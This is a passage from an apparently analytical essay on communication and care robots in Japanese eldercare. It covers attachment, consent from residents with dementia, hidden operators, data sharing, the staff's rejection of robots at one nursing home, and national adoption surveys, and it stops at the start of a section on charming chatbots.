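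The questionnaire scores are harder to interpret. Avoidance towards people hardly changed between the two measurements, but both were taken after participants had lived with the robot, so they cannot show whether it had made anyone more withdrawn. For some participants, the gap between their comfort with robots and with people widened after the robot was taken away. This included the woman who said she had become more open, but she may have become more comfortable with robots without becoming less comfortable with people.

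There were also signs of interference. For example, one woman left Nagata and colleagues' study because of interrupted video calls. In the nursing home, the robot encouraged a resident to talk to others and, it seems, to quarrel with them.

Of the five women who got the robot back, one eventually gave it up. Her loneliness score had fallen from 34 to 26. Her visits from family and her days at a day centre had increased, so the robot clearly hadn't driven people away. The extra human company may explain why she was less lonely, and perhaps why she could do without the robot.

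For enthusiasts, a robot can be a shared hobby. Three friends interviewed by Kamino and colleagues had promised that if one of them died, the others would look after that person's robot dog. Paro also gave care home residents something to talk about with each other.

Sometimes there was no human contact for a robot to replace. One man told Kamino and colleagues that his mother's hospital barred human visitors but let her keep her robot dog, which was with her when she died. The dog was better than no company, but that would not justify keeping her family out.

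Whether families and care homes cut back on contact is a separate question, and the most important one for Sparrow and Sparrow's worry about cost-cutting. None of these studies reports how many visits, phone calls or minutes of staff time people received before, during and after the time they had a robot. A care home could collect these figures from its visitor book and staff records. The evidence so far suggests that robots often prompt conversation when they are new, but it does not show whether they change the total amount of human contact.

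### Attachment or dependency?

Researchers often use "attachment" for anything from liking a robot to grieving for it. Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, propose four questions to sort these relationships:

- Is there a lasting tie, in which the robot matters to the person, they seek it out and they are distressed when it goes?
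- Do they prefer this particular robot to an otherwise identical one?
- Does its presence regulate their body, for example by reducing their response to stress?
- Do they turn to it for safety when something frightens them, and explore more confidently when it is there?

Khan and Blagrove use "attachment" much more strictly than people ordinarily do, only for relationships that meet the first, second and fourth conditions. A small child's relationship with her father meets them if she runs to him when a dog barks and explores the playground while he sits nearby. Khan and Blagrove call a relationship that meets only the first condition an "affectional tie".

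By these standards, the Osaka study shows that most participants had an affectional tie to the robot. The researchers didn't offer anyone a choice between robots, measure stress or test whether people sought the robot when afraid. But one woman said the robot reassured her when she felt down, which hints at the fourth condition.

There is also some accidental evidence against the second condition. During the 18-month loans, the researchers replaced the women's customised robots with ordinary shop models that looked the same. Four of the five women noticed no difference. The fifth was confused because the new robot's count of days since it was first switched on had restarted. Most of them seem to have cared about RoBoHoN as a character rather than one particular machine.

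Khan and Blagrove think that AIBO owners met the second condition, since they paid to repair their own dogs instead of adopting a working replacement. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Sony didn't unveil a new model until January 2018, so for years the only replacement was another old AIBO. The owners' feelings about scratches are more convincing, because scratches are among the few things that distinguish one AIBO from another.

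None of these four questions is directly about whether someone is dependent. To address that, Khan and Blagrove draw on a theory that the body adjusts to a partner's regular presence and relies on it to keep stress in check. If the partner disappears, the person becomes worse off than before the relationship, at least for a while, as in Mrs Endo's story. Khan and Blagrove warn that mood questionnaires and records of use could miss such dependency, because people may not notice it themselves until the robot goes. The nursing home staff who discovered the robot's calming effect only after its removal may have seen an example. But the theory comes from studies of people and animals, and Khan and Blagrove found no study showing that anyone's body depended on one particular robot in this way.

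The Japanese data show ordinary attachment, and for most people the distress was brief. One of the 13 participants probably became dependent, or perhaps two if the woman who thought about the robot seven times a day counts. With so few participants, one case in 13 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 36 percent. Even a 5 percent rate would matter to a care home that planned to lend robots to 100 residents and later take them back, because about five residents would become dependent.

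Khan and Blagrove advise against deliberately separating vulnerable people from robots for research, and would rather study interruptions that happen anyway. Yamazaki and colleagues suggest assessing people before removal and letting those at high risk keep the robot or get it back. An identical replacement would probably satisfy most RoBoHoN users if it kept the old settings, but not an AIBO owner who treasures the scratches on the original. The three people in Osaka who bought their own robot avoided separation for now, but they will face it again if Sharp stops repairing the robots.

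## Who consented, and to what?

In the Osaka group home where three women with Alzheimer's disease held Telenoid, the home's manager, the doctor in charge and the women's families gave consent. Kuwamura and colleagues don't report asking the women themselves, or telling them that a student was speaking through the robot. Two ethics committees approved the study, and the researchers stopped a conversation if a woman was unwilling to talk. Whether that was enough is hard to say, partly because a robot in a care home raises three separate questions:

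- Does the resident agree to take part in research, with its tests and observers?
- Does she agree to have the robot around as part of her daily care?
- Does she agree to let other people collect what she says and does near it?

A resident may agree to some parts of a robot study and object to others. For example, a hypothetical resident, Mrs Oka, might love having a robot on her lap and not mind a student taking notes, but be furious to learn that a camera was running. Staff could correctly infer from her smile that she was happy with the robot, but they would be wrong to assume she was also happy with the camera.

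### What Japanese rules require

Proxy consent is permission that someone else gives on a person's behalf. Assent is the person's own expressed willingness to take part, even if she doesn't understand the whole study.

Japan's national ethical guidelines for medical research on people took effect in April 2015, and the government merged them with its rules for genetic research in 2021. The guidelines allow proxy consent for an adult who can't decide for herself whether to take part. Researchers have to justify including such people and explain how they will choose the proxies, who are usually close relatives. If the person can still express a wish about taking part, the researchers must try to get her assent. If she refuses, they must try to respect her refusal, unless the study is likely to benefit her health directly and the proxy agrees.

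That exception could matter a lot for communication robots, since a keen developer might call almost any pleasant robot beneficial. Paro's small and uncertain benefits would be a poor reason to override anyone's refusal. Some robot studies count as engineering rather than medical research, so the guidelines may not apply to them, although university committees often review them anyway.

Adult guardianship deals with other decisions. A family court can appoint a guardian for someone who lacks capacity, or a helper with narrower powers for someone who still has some. Japan introduced this system in April 2000, alongside long-term care insurance. A guardian manages the person's money and signs contracts for her, including the one with the care home, and must respect her wishes when doing so. The guardian has no general power to consent to medical treatment. Only about 250,000 people were using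 the system at the end of 2024, while millions had dementia, so most families make decisions without a court appointment.

A robot in the day room can fall outside these rules. It isn't medical treatment, and the resident doesn't sign a contract for it. Care homes must explain each resident's care plan and get written agreement to it, but the plan need not include a robot seal used during recreation.

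### Saying no on the day

Researchers can ask healthy people for consent directly. In *Multiscale Entropy Quantifies the Differential Effect of the Medium Embodiment*, a laboratory study of Telenoid, 20 people aged 62 to 80 with no neurological or psychiatric disorder gave written consent. The three women in the group home were 85 to 96. Before the fieldwork, two of them scored 12 and 17 out of 30 on the MMSE, and the third scored 0, so no consent form could have enabled her to give informed consent.

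The study had to rely mostly on these women's assent. Kuwamura and colleagues adapted the sessions to how each woman was that day, and she held Telenoid only if she didn't refuse it. These precautions were sensible, and the researchers took them before the national guidelines came into force. But they report ten sessions with each woman without saying how many conversations they cut short or how often anyone declined. Repeated refusals would change how readers judge a woman's willingness.

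Refusals by people with dementia are also easy to explain away. The care workers' assessment of the 85-year-old listed refusal among her behavioural problems, next to apathy and incontinence. Kuwamura and colleagues likewise attribute residents' refusals to get up or eat lunch to symptoms of dementia. Some of these refusals surely are symptoms. But a care worker used to seeing a pushed-away plate as a symptom may see a pushed-away robot the same way, and then assent no longer protects anyone.

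The paper also says that "residents must be discouraged from losing interest" in a robot. The researchers worried that robots would end up in a corner, as ifbot did. But losing interest is one of the few ways someone who can't understand a consent form can withdraw from a study.

### Who else was in the room?

The conversations took place in the dining room or the TV room. A surveillance camera in each room and one mobile camera recorded them. Kuwamura and colleagues don't say whether other residents were present or had agreed to the filming, so residents who weren't in the study may also have been recorded.

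Shared rooms make consent a problem even without cameras. An hour of Paro in a group home's common room is a mild imposition, and most people in the American nursing home ignored the seal. A robot that leads a quiz out loud is harder to ignore, especially for residents who need someone to push their wheelchair out of the room. The studies mostly describe people who used the robots and contain little about those who would have preferred to avoid them.

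A care home could cheaply let residents avoid the robot by keeping one sitting room free of robots or putting the robot's hours on the timetable. Researchers could then count how many residents leave when it arrives, which would measure its popularity better than the smiles of those who stay.

### Who is behind the voice?

When someone talks to Telenoid, another person is listening through it. In Osaka, an experimenter carried the robot in and sat down in front of each woman, while a gerontology student elsewhere spoke through it and watched her on a monitor. The students sometimes used a voice changer to sound younger, and all three women treated the robot as a child or a baby. They may have been playing along, but their behavior gave no sign that anyone had told them about the student.

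Explaining once wouldn't have been enough anyway, because the 96-year-old did not remember her earlier meetings with Telenoid and the 93-year-old rarely did. Someone who forgets this much needs to be told who is speaking at every meeting, and perhaps again halfway through. Even people with good memories could forget about the operator during a trial as long as Sabelli and colleagues', in which one person spoke through a robot for three and a half months.

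Staff at a Sendai nursing home speak to residents through the Telenoid robot, according to CGTN's *Robots take part in Japan's elderly care* (2019). Its plain face is meant to let residents imagine someone familiar. The robot also helps relatives and staff monitor residents when they can't be there in person.

Those two uses conflict. A resident might mistake the voice for her grandson's and tell him that the night nurse is rough with her. If one of the nurse's colleagues is at the computer, the resident has complained to the staff without choosing to, whether that gets her help or a reputation for being difficult.

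Kuwamura and colleagues' idea of using Telenoid when a resident won't get up or eat has a similar problem. They reason that people who refuse a request sometimes agree when someone else asks. But the "someone else" could be the same care worker, speaking through the robot in a child's voice. The resident has already refused her and can't tell that the same person is asking again. The care worker could avoid this deception and keep some of the benefit by first saying who she is, for example, "It's Yoshida, from the kitchen."

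People who use other robots have suggested a similar fix. In *User Acceptance of a Home Robotic Assistant for Individuals With Physical Disabilities*, researchers told participants that remote operators could connect through a robot in their home. Seven weren't worried about privacy, but they liked the idea of a sound or light to announce that someone was connecting. Two disliked the thought of people looking in unannounced and suggested a log they could check.

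A resident with dementia might not know what a light meant, so a spoken announcement would suit her better, and the log would be more useful to her family. The announcement and the log would matter more if volunteers operated Telenoid from home, as its developers hope, because strangers could then see into the dining room.

### Telling a robot about your losses

A robot can also pass on messages without hiding anyone. Noguchi (2022), in *Adaptive and Expressive Social Mediator Robots That Facilitate Remote Communication Between Humans*, studied small tabletop robots that take a spoken message from an older person and send it to a relative. Noguchi defines such a robot as one that users know is a third party. The aim was to help older people talk about losing their health, money, friends or reasons to live, which they find hard to discuss even with those close to them.

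In one experiment, Noguchi, Hiroko Kamide and Fumihide Tanaka recruited 21 people, with an average age of 72, who had adult daughters. Each met a student who would play the daughter, then went to a separate room and told her about a recent pleasure, an unforgettable experience and a health worry. They used a phone, a robot that nodded and asked what it should tell her, or the same robot with only beeps and coloured lights. Everyone tried all three, but the comparison uses only the first one each person tried, so there are seven people in each group.

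Afterwards they rated how easy it was to talk about various topics in this way, from 1 (quite hard) to 6 (quite easy).

| Topic | Nodding, talking robot | Phone | Beeping robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday experiences | 5.11 | 4.29 | 3.82 |
| Looking back on life | 4.86 | 4.33 | 4.00 |
| Losses | 4.31 | 2.94 | 2.86 |

Only the differences for losses were clearly significant. People using the phone or the beeping robot put losses on the hard side of the scale, while those using the friendlier robot put them on the easy side. Apparently, having a machine in the middle helped only if it was friendly.

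This is the most direct Japanese evidence that charm makes it easier to talk about private troubles, but it comes from very small groups. The researchers measured how easy people said it was to talk, not how much they revealed. Everyone also knew that the "daughter" was a student with three stock replies.

The nodding robot also asked for confirmation before it sent a message, whereas the beeping robot sent the message as soon as the 20 seconds of recording were up. People may have found the nodding robot easier to confide in because it gave them a chance to change their minds. Another of Noguchi's experiments supports this explanation, since older people felt less anxious when they knew that the robot would deliver their message in a way that suited them. If the explanation is right, asking permission more often might get people to say more.

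Noguchi also studied which robot personalities encourage people to talk. In an online survey, 589 people over 65 watched clips of four robots hearing about someone's trouble. All of them had a trouble they had never told their family or friends about. One robot responded that it was in a panic. Outgoing, calm people wanted to say more to a robot that shared both traits, but outgoing, anxious people wanted to say less to a robot that was also outgoing and anxious.

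A well-matched robot could do a lot of good for a widower who has never told anyone that he can't afford his heating. But a manufacturer that knew his personality could tune the robot to get him to disclose more. He would have agreed to own a robot, and perhaps to send his daughter messages, but not to have the robot tuned for that purpose.

### Who would people share their data with?

Noguchi's participants knew who would get their messages. Recordings from other robots might go to care staff, researchers or the manufacturer. Sayuri Suwa, a professor of nursing at Chiba University, complained in a University of Tokyo release (2023) that users and developers in Japan weren't discussing privacy or the proper use of personal information from care robots. She and Hiroo Ide have worked on several surveys about this. *Developing a model to explain users' ethical perceptions* (Ide, Suwa and colleagues,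 2023) covered Ireland, Finland and Japan.

About 80 percent of users were willing to share personal data in a later survey by Yumi Akuta, Suwa, Ide and others, published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. Its results cover 1,122 actual or potential users and 83 developers. Chiba University's *Survey shows broad openness among users* reports that the 80 percent would share data such as vital signs and voice recordings with healthcare professionals for research. Only 40 to 50 percent would share the same data with robot companies.

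The developers' main concerns were safety and privacy. Most potential users are happy to hand over their data, but developers know what a microphone picks up and where the recording goes, and they get the blame if it leaks. The two groups differ less than this suggests, because users who favoured robots also said that protecting privacy was important.

A relative may have only these figures to go on when he guesses what a person with dementia would have wanted. As a rough estimate, he would be wrong one time in five if he agreed to share her data with health professionals, and at least half the time if he agreed to share it with a company. This is a problem for talking robots, because a machine like RoBoHoN can't hold a conversation without sending recordings out of the home.

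People seem warier when the question is about recording itself. Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,082 adults with an average age of 64 for *Comfort and Data Sharing With Artificial Companion Robots Among an Online Cohort*. Only 15 percent were at least somewhat comfortable with a companion robot recording their conversations. The Japanese question was about giving data to professionals for research, so the difference between the results doesn't show that Japanese people care less about privacy. In both surveys, people were fairly willing to let their doctors have the data.

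Ide, Suwa and colleagues analysed answers from 525 people in Japan, 163 in Ireland and 170 in Finland for *A comparative study to elucidate factors explaining willingness to use home-care robots*. In all three countries, people with a positive impression of robots were more willing to use one, according to Chiba University's *Researchers assess factors influencing willingness to use home-care robots* (2024). Convenience was a distinctive factor in Japan, as was the robot's design in Finland.

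This is weak evidence against the idea that Japanese users are easily won over by a cute robot. The survey's definition of a home-care robot included monitoring systems as well as companions, and respondents looked at pictures rather than interacting with a robot that could snuggle up to them.

### Does charm undermine consent?

If someone can't understand an explanation, carers and researchers have to judge her consent by whether she reaches for the robot, smiles and stays, or pushes it away. But designers of communication robots have spent decades working out how to make people reach, smile and stay. The better they succeed, the less carers and researchers can tell from her behaviour whether she would have agreed to everything that comes with the robot.

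Kuwamura and colleagues also tried tablets and video chat with residents who showed an interest, but the residents soon gave the devices back. They hugged the more charming Telenoid, although a video call is more honest, since it lets a resident see who is talking to her. This is only a hint that charm made the difference, because tablets are also fiddly and someone with dementia may give one back for that reason alone.

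Taken too far, the argument would make every pleasant thing suspect. Liking something is usually an excellent reason to have it, and nobody thinks a good cook undermines people's consent by tempting them to eat a lunch they had meant to skip. The argument is much stronger when applied to things unrelated to what the person likes. A woman who enjoys hugging Telenoid very likely wants to go on hugging it, but her enjoyment doesn't show that she wants a student to watch her or a camera to film the TV room.

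One good reply is that keeping a comforting object from someone also overrides her wishes. Suppose Mrs Oka, a retired judge, reaches for Paro every afternoon. Her son asks the staff to put it away because, he says, she would once have been mortified to be seen stroking a toy. He may well be right about how she used to feel, but taking Paro away would override what she wants now.

Ronald Dworkin argued that the values people held while competent should govern their care after they develop dementia. Rebecca Dresser replied that this gives too little weight to the person as she is now. Dworkin's view is much more persuasive when someone has refused an operation in advance than it is here, where the woman wants a toy seal that does her no harm. The son should probably let her have it.

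That reply justifies only giving her the robot, not filming her with it. Filming is unnecessary with Paro, since the seal works just as well with the room's cameras off. Telenoid can't do anything without a person listening, so whoever puts it in her arms has to tell her who is listening and remind her the next day.

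## Did care workers come to rely on the robots?

Care homes across Japan now rely heavily on bed sensors, much less on lifting machines, and hardly at all on robots that talk. In one nursing home that a researcher studied closely, staff tried three robots and kept none of them. Care workers can refuse a robot more easily than most residents can, so whether they use one is good evidence of how much they trust and value it.

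### Seven months at Sakura

The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months at a publicly funded nursing home that he calls Sakura. Its 80 residents were 89 years old on average, and its 37 care workers were 44. Almost all the residents had some dementia or a serious physical disability, and more than half used wheelchairs.

Wright told the anthropologist Jason Danely in *Relatives and Robots* that he first watched how staff cared for people without robots. He then followed trials of the lifting robot Hug, the robotic seal Paro and the humanoid Pepper, and saw what happened after the robots were gone. The trials lasted six weeks, according to Allison's review of *Robots Won't Save Japan*, Wright's 2023 book about this fieldwork.

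Because Wright knew the home before the robots came, he could see which tasks were new. But he had no second home to compare it with, and six weeks may be too short for staff to become quick at using a machine.

### The lifting robot

Hug moves a person between bed, wheelchair and toilet. Care workers rejected it, perhaps more firmly than either of the other robots, although Wright says they were expected to be eager to use it. Staff at Sakura did about 400 lifts a day by hand, and more than 80 percent told Wright they had back pain. Allison puts the figure at 58 percent.

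Some of their reasons were practical. Hundt (2024), in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, points out that a care worker had to move the robot before she could move the resident. Hug was too big for some rooms and corridors, and it could delay everyone else. A home does so many lifts that if fetching Hug and putting it back added two minutes to each one, staff would lose more than 13 hours a day.

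Other reasons were moral. Care workers wanted to care with their own hands, and one said that Hug moved residents "like a piece of luggage". Staff and residents also joked and gossiped during lifts by hand, and the physical contact gave both peace of mind. Staff often talked about *yorisou*, which Danely translates as "snuggling up", and felt the machine put distance between them and the residents.

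Staff made these objections because they thought using Hug was disrespectful, not because they feared it would drop someone, so they could have objected even with full performance trust in the robot. They may have been wrong about what residents find disrespectful, though, since people in the survey by Achou and colleagues accepted technology most readily for help with moving around.

### The entertainer

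Pepper was meant to help with recreation. The home's manager was very keen at first for it to sing the national anthem or local songs, hoping this would impress residents and staff, but he couldn't choose the songs on the trial model. He had been less impressed by Kabochan, the talking doll, which he called "good sales material" but not a real robot.

Pepper could save labour only if it kept residents busy while staff did something else. But Marshall (2023), in another review of the book, reports that residents got little out of any of the three robots unless staff joined in. A care worker who has to stand beside Pepper and encourage people isn't free to help someone to the toilet. She could lead the exercises herself and avoid the extra work of starting up the robot.

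Researchers had trouble separating the robot's effect from the facilitator's. The facilitator also costs money, so the robot saves a manager nothing if the facilitator has to be there every time.

### Ito and the seal

Paro was the most popular of the three robots with residents. Some welcomed it, and one, whom Wright calls Ito, formed a strong bond with it. She had dementia and was fond of animals. According to Hundt, she wanted to eat with Paro and take it back to her room to be alone with it. She also spoke to people less often.

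Staff disagreed about whether this was good for her. Some said Paro was "really good for Ito" and gave her stimulation. Others felt distaste and unease, and worried that it was making her dementia worse by encouraging her to retreat into her room and a world of her own.

Attachments like this can cause worry and also create work. Wright cites the researcher Cathrine Hasse's account of a home that had to reorganise its routines because care workers needed to watch a resident with Paro more carefully.

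If the second group of staff was right, Ito had become dependent on Paro, because using it was reducing her contact with other people. That would make her a rare example of someone harmed by keeping a robot rather than by losing it.

### Why the director kept none of them

The director decided that none of the three robots had saved enough of the care workers' time. Staff had to clean, store, maintain, update and move them. A plan that counts only the lifts or exercise classes a robot takes over leaves out this work. The robots also raised the home's costs. Wright concludes that the robots "displaced rather than replaced human labor". Care workers spent less time on skilled work, such as talking with residents and getting to know them, and more time looking after machines.

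The staff weren't hostile to technology in general. They kept their records on iPads, and the home later bought robotic vacuum cleaners, which did a chore nobody wanted. But Paro and Pepper were meant to help with the part of the work that many care workers liked best.

Wright partly blames the way engineers develop care robots. Before going to Sakura, he spent three months at AIST with the engineers running the government's care robot project, and found very little connection between them and the people who would use the machines. Hundt, however, cites interviews by Hsu and colleagues (2020) in which some Japanese roboticists said they had wanted to work with users but their organisations wouldn't give them the resources.

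The director's judgment is somewhat credible because the home's management initially had high hopes for at least one of the robots. But it came from a single home that had borrowed the robots for a short time. The trial by Inoue and colleagues also provides weak evidence against it, since carers felt less burdened when visits with Paro were more frequent.

Sakura may not have been unusual. Wright interviewed managers and staff at several other Japanese homes that had bought care robots, and people from robot companies, and found substantial evidence that homes had largely stopped using the robots within a few months. He also cites a study of Telenoid in Danish care facilities, where staff rejected it because it took extra time.

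### Did Paro do better than the staff thought?

Hundt, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, admires Wright's book but thinks Wright observes residents mostly from the outside. He argues that the description of Ito fits a more favourable account of Paro than the staff or Wright gave.

A day room is noisy and bright, and some people with dementia find that overwhelming. Ito may have gone to her room because it was calmer. Carrying Paro gave her a reason to leave that staff could understand, and stroking it may have soothed her. Hundt suggests that some care home residents have undiagnosed autism, and that an intense interest in Paro might bring them relief. If that was true of Ito, taking Paro away and pressing her to socialise would remove something that helped her and add a new strain.

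He doesn't claim to know that this was true of Ito, and he has no new observations of her. The suggestion about autism is particularly speculative. But he is right that the same behaviour fits both accounts, and that "distaste and unease" describes how the staff felt rather than how she was doing.

Care workers could have looked for signs that favored one account over the other. Hundt's reading would be more likely if Ito came back from her room calmer and ate better. The worried staff would have a stronger case if she stopped seeing a friend she used to enjoy spending time with. They could also have tried a quiet room without Paro, and if she was just as content there, she had needed the quiet more than the robot.

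Even under Hundt's interpretation, Paro might not be worth buying. He lists its price, extra work for staff, stigma and the risk of infection as reasons for caution, and says researchers should compare robots with non-robotic alternatives.

### What happened when prefectures paid for robots?

Wright's findings suggest that robots make care work harder, and so might drive staff away. But in a 2017 national survey of 857 nursing homes, Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026, *Robots and labor in the service sector*) found that homes with robots seemed to employ more people and have less trouble keeping them.

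A simple comparison of staffing in homes with and without robots would be misleading. Homes with robots averaged about 48 care workers and homes without them about 40, but the homes with robots were also more likely to have a human resources manager and to have raised wages to keep staff, which could explain the larger workforce. On the other hand, a home might buy a robot because it can't find workers, which would make the effect of robots on staffing look worse than it is.

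Eggleston and colleagues used subsidies to separate the effect of robots from the effect of good management. From 2015, some prefectures paid part of the price of a care robot, typically half, up to 100,000 yen in 2017. Each prefecture planned how many robots to subsidise, and the plans ranged from none to more than one per nursing home. A prefecture's plan doesn't depend on whether a particular home has a good manager. If the prefectures are otherwise alike, any difference in staffing between generous and less generous ones should come from the extra robots.

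Suppose one prefecture plans half a robot more per home than its neighbour, and its homes have 6 percent more care workers on average. The researchers estimate that planning that many more robots makes a home about 21 percentage points more likely to have one. This means only about a fifth of the homes have a robot because of the subsidy, so those homes must account for the whole difference in staffing. Dividing 6 by 0.21 gives an effect of nearly 29 percent for each of them.

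Eggleston and colleagues estimate that having a robot was associated with 28 percent more care workers and 39 percent more nurses. Where there was a robot, managers were also 26 percentage points less likely to say that keeping staff was a problem, although the plausible range is about 2 to 50 points.

All the growth came from workers on flexible contracts, many of them part-time. The number of regular employees didn't change significantly. Eggleston and colleagues had no data on hours, so a home that replaced one full-time worker with two half-time workers would count as having grown. They accept that the total amount of work may not have changed.

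One of the estimates is also suspiciously large. The paper describes the number of care workers on flexible contracts as roughly doubling, from an average of about 12. But it measures staff numbers on a logarithmic scale, where its estimate of 1.06 means the number nearly triples. It is hard to believe that a bed sensor or a lifting suit led a nursing home to take on more than 20 extra people.

Prefectures that subsidised robots generously may have differed in other ways that affect staffing. The researchers found similar labour markets in prefectures with and without the subsidies, and they allowed for other subsidies aimed at securing workers. Still, the direction of the results is more believable than their size.

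### Which robots made the difference?

The staffing and retention estimates combine all types of robot, so the best clue to which types might matter is what the homes had bought. In 2017, 14.9 percent had monitoring robots, which alert staff when someone gets out of bed or falls. Lifting aids were in 7.7 percent of homes, and aids for walking, bathing or using the toilet were in 5.3 percent. Only 2.8 percent, or about 24 homes, had a communication robot. Most homes with any robot had a monitoring one, so monitoring probably accounts for much of the effect, if the effect is real.

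In January 2020, Eggleston and colleagues also asked more than 700 managers what robots did for staff. About 86 percent agreed that wearable lifting aids reduced physical strain, and 72 percent agreed that monitoring robots relieved mental stress. They cite one finding in favour of communication robots, Obayashi and Masuyama's report that the robots eased the burden on night staff.

The national results therefore don't contradict Wright's. None of the three robots at Sakura was a monitoring device, and two were of a type that hardly any home in the survey owned.

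Both studies also cover migrant workers. Wright suggested that robots might make it easier to bring in foreign carers, for instance by helping with language barriers. Homes with robots were more likely to employ foreign workers (20.8 percent compared with 14.3 percent). The subsidy comparison gave no sign that the robots were the reason, but it was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

### What do care homes use now?

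The Care Work Foundation, which ran the 2017 survey, asked 8,955 care providers in October 2025 which devices they used every day. Actu Alt Plus' *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (2026) reports that 66.7 percent of residential facilities used bed sensors and 9.1 percent used lifting aids. Among providers, including day centres and home helpers, 1.0 percent made daily use of robots that talk with residents.

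Subsidies don't explain this order. They now go up to 1 million yen for a lifting or bathing machine and 300,000 yen for most other devices, yet sensors are about seven times as common as lifting aids.

The health ministry, 厚生労働省, ran a separate survey in autumn 2025 and also asked providers whether they had stopped using devices they had bought. Its adoption rates differ from the foundation's because it counted ownership instead of daily use, and because its category of monitoring devices is not the same as the foundation's "bed sensors". The first column below covers residential and overnight facilities, and the others cover every provider that had bought the device.

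| Device | Facilities that have it | Buyers that no longer use it | Buyers that noticed less strain on staff | Buyers that noticed none of the benefits they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 47.2% | 1.8% | 78.2% | 1.2% |
| Bathing | 26.2% | 2.7% | 90.8% | 1.3% |
| Lifting | 15.8% | 18.7% | 83.9% | 6.9% |
| Communication | 2.9% | 18.8% | 45.0% | 11.5% |

Buyers gave up lifting aids and communication robots at almost the same rate. Engineers design communication robots to be endearing, giving Paro eyelashes and Palro songs, but they don't do this for lifting aids. If charm strongly influenced the people who decide whether to keep a robot, they should have kept communication robots more often than other devices that did equally little for staff. The table shows no sign of this, but the test is crude because homes buy the two devices for different purposes.

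About four in five buyers of communication robots said they were still using them, a less gloomy picture than Wright got from his interviews. But only 191 providers had bought one, and "still using" could mean once a month. The survey also oversampled providers that earn supplements connected with technology or better working practices, and these are probably keener on such devices than most.

The most common reason for buying a communication robot was to improve care. This reason was given by 82.7 percent of buyers, and 67.0 percent said they had seen this benefit. A robot bought to cheer people up hasn't failed if it doesn't save staff time. However, these are the impressions of providers that chose to buy the robots, so they have a reason to think the money was well spent.

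### Relying on a sensor at night

The clearest evidence of reliance concerns the monitoring devices. Night staff traditionally walk from room to room at fixed times to check on residents. Among the 2,705 providers still using monitoring devices, 40.4 percent had switched from fixed rounds to visits based on each resident's condition, and 35.8 percent made their rounds less often. A quarter hadn't changed their rounds, and only 3.3 percent had cut the number of staff on duty at night.

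Care workers need performance trust to skip the 2 a.m. round and rely on a sensor. If the sensor misses a resident's fall, they may not find her until morning. By contrast, if Pepper fails during an exercise class, the care worker next to it can carry on without it.

The survey didn't cover how many falls the sensors miss, so it can't show whether this trust matches the sensors' reliability. Nearly three-quarters of buyers said the devices had helped to prevent accidents and near misses, which is encouraging, but a home that checks on residents less often may also notice fewer near misses. To find out how many falls the sensors miss, a home would need to compare their alerts with falls that staff discovered in some other way.

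Staff trusted the sensor this much even though it wasn't designed to be cute. They could see whether an alert matched what they found in the room, so every night they had a chance to learn how reliable it was. Most residents never get such clear feedback about a communication robot.

### What became of Pepper?

In 2018, about 500 Japanese care homes were using Pepper for games, exercise and simple conversation, according to the World Economic Forum's *Robots are helping to take care of Japanese senior citizens* (2018). A manager at SoftBank's robotics unit said some care workers found Pepper difficult to set up. They wanted it to respond to voice commands and move around by itself, which SoftBank hoped to make possible that year.

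SoftBank has since discontinued Pepper, but it also sold the robot to other businesses, so the decision doesn't reflect care workers' views alone. Gulf Today's *AI is coming for our aging parents ready or not* (2026) describes a Pepper slumped in the corner of a care facility until someone rebooted it for an exercise class. A handler stood beside it and did the same movements, so eight years after the manager listed what they wanted, this Pepper still took up a staff member's time.

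The same journalist saw some patients who seemed drawn to a robotic stuffed animal that cooed and reacted to touch. Its artificial bark rang in the journalist's ears for hours afterwards. Unlike residents, who can hand the animal back when they have had enough, care workers may hear it for a whole shift.

A smaller robot may suit this work better. Zenkoukai, a care operator that has embraced new technology, still makes only limited use of robots, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. At one of its facilities in Tokyo, a doll-sized robot sings pop songs and leads stretching exercises. A care worker stays with this robot too, but the other staff do more urgent tasks.

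### Were the staff better judges than the residents?

Care workers were probably right about which robots saved labour. Care homes kept the sensors and vacuum cleaners, which did work that staff wanted done, and mostly didn't use robots that talk. Residents' affection would have been a poor guide to which robots saved labour. Residents at Sakura liked Paro best, but the director didn't keep it because it didn't save enough time.

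Lifting machines are the main exception. Most buyers noticed less strain on their staff, but nearly one in five had stopped using the machines. At Sakura, care workers with sore backs kept lifting by hand because they thought it was kinder.

It is less clear that staff were better judges of what helped the residents. Care workers had to clean and charge Paro, while residents enjoyed its company without doing that work, so the two groups probably valued the seal differently. Even if a care worker was right that Paro wasted her time, Ito could still be right to want it at lunch. Staff also disagreed about Ito herself. Some thought Paro was good for her, and others who had watched her thought it was making her worse.

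## What does this predict for charming conversational AI?

The director of the Sakura nursing home could borrow three robots for six weeks and send them all back, but an older person who talks to a chatbot at home usually has nobody to make that decision for her. If people respond to charming chatbots as they did to the robots, most will come to little harm, but a minority will become dependent on the program or believe things about it that aren't true. Experiments with chatbots are broadly consistent with this prediction, though few of them focus on older people. They also suggest that making a chatbot friendlier can make its answers worse, a problem that Paro couldn't have.

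### What is different about a chatbot?

Much of Paro's charm was physical. A chatbot on a phone has no fur or weight, so its charm has to come from jokes, sympathy, claims to have feelings and apparent interest in the user. Results that depend on touch, such as people feeling loved while they hugged a cushion, are therefore weak evidence about chatbots, and the studies of talking robots are a better guide.

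A chatbot also gives advice about almost anything, including medical and legal questions, so it has far more chances to be wrong than a robot that announces breakfast. It is available at three in the morning, when staff would have put Paro away. The company that runs it can change its personality overnight. Nobody sits beside the user to notice misunderstandings, as the occupational therapist did with Palro.

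A chatbot's memory seems to matter less than one might expect. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) let some participants' chatbots draw on earlier conversations and blocked this for others. Participants noticed, rating the chatbot's memory at 84 out of 100 with access and 33 without, but access had little effect on most other results.

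The same researchers, from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year. Of these, 68 percent had used a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, and 5 percent had used one designed for companionship. The odds of using AI for these purposes fell by about 2 percent with each year of age, so a 75-year-old's odds would be about 40 percent of a 30-year-old's.

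### Does warmth make the answers worse?

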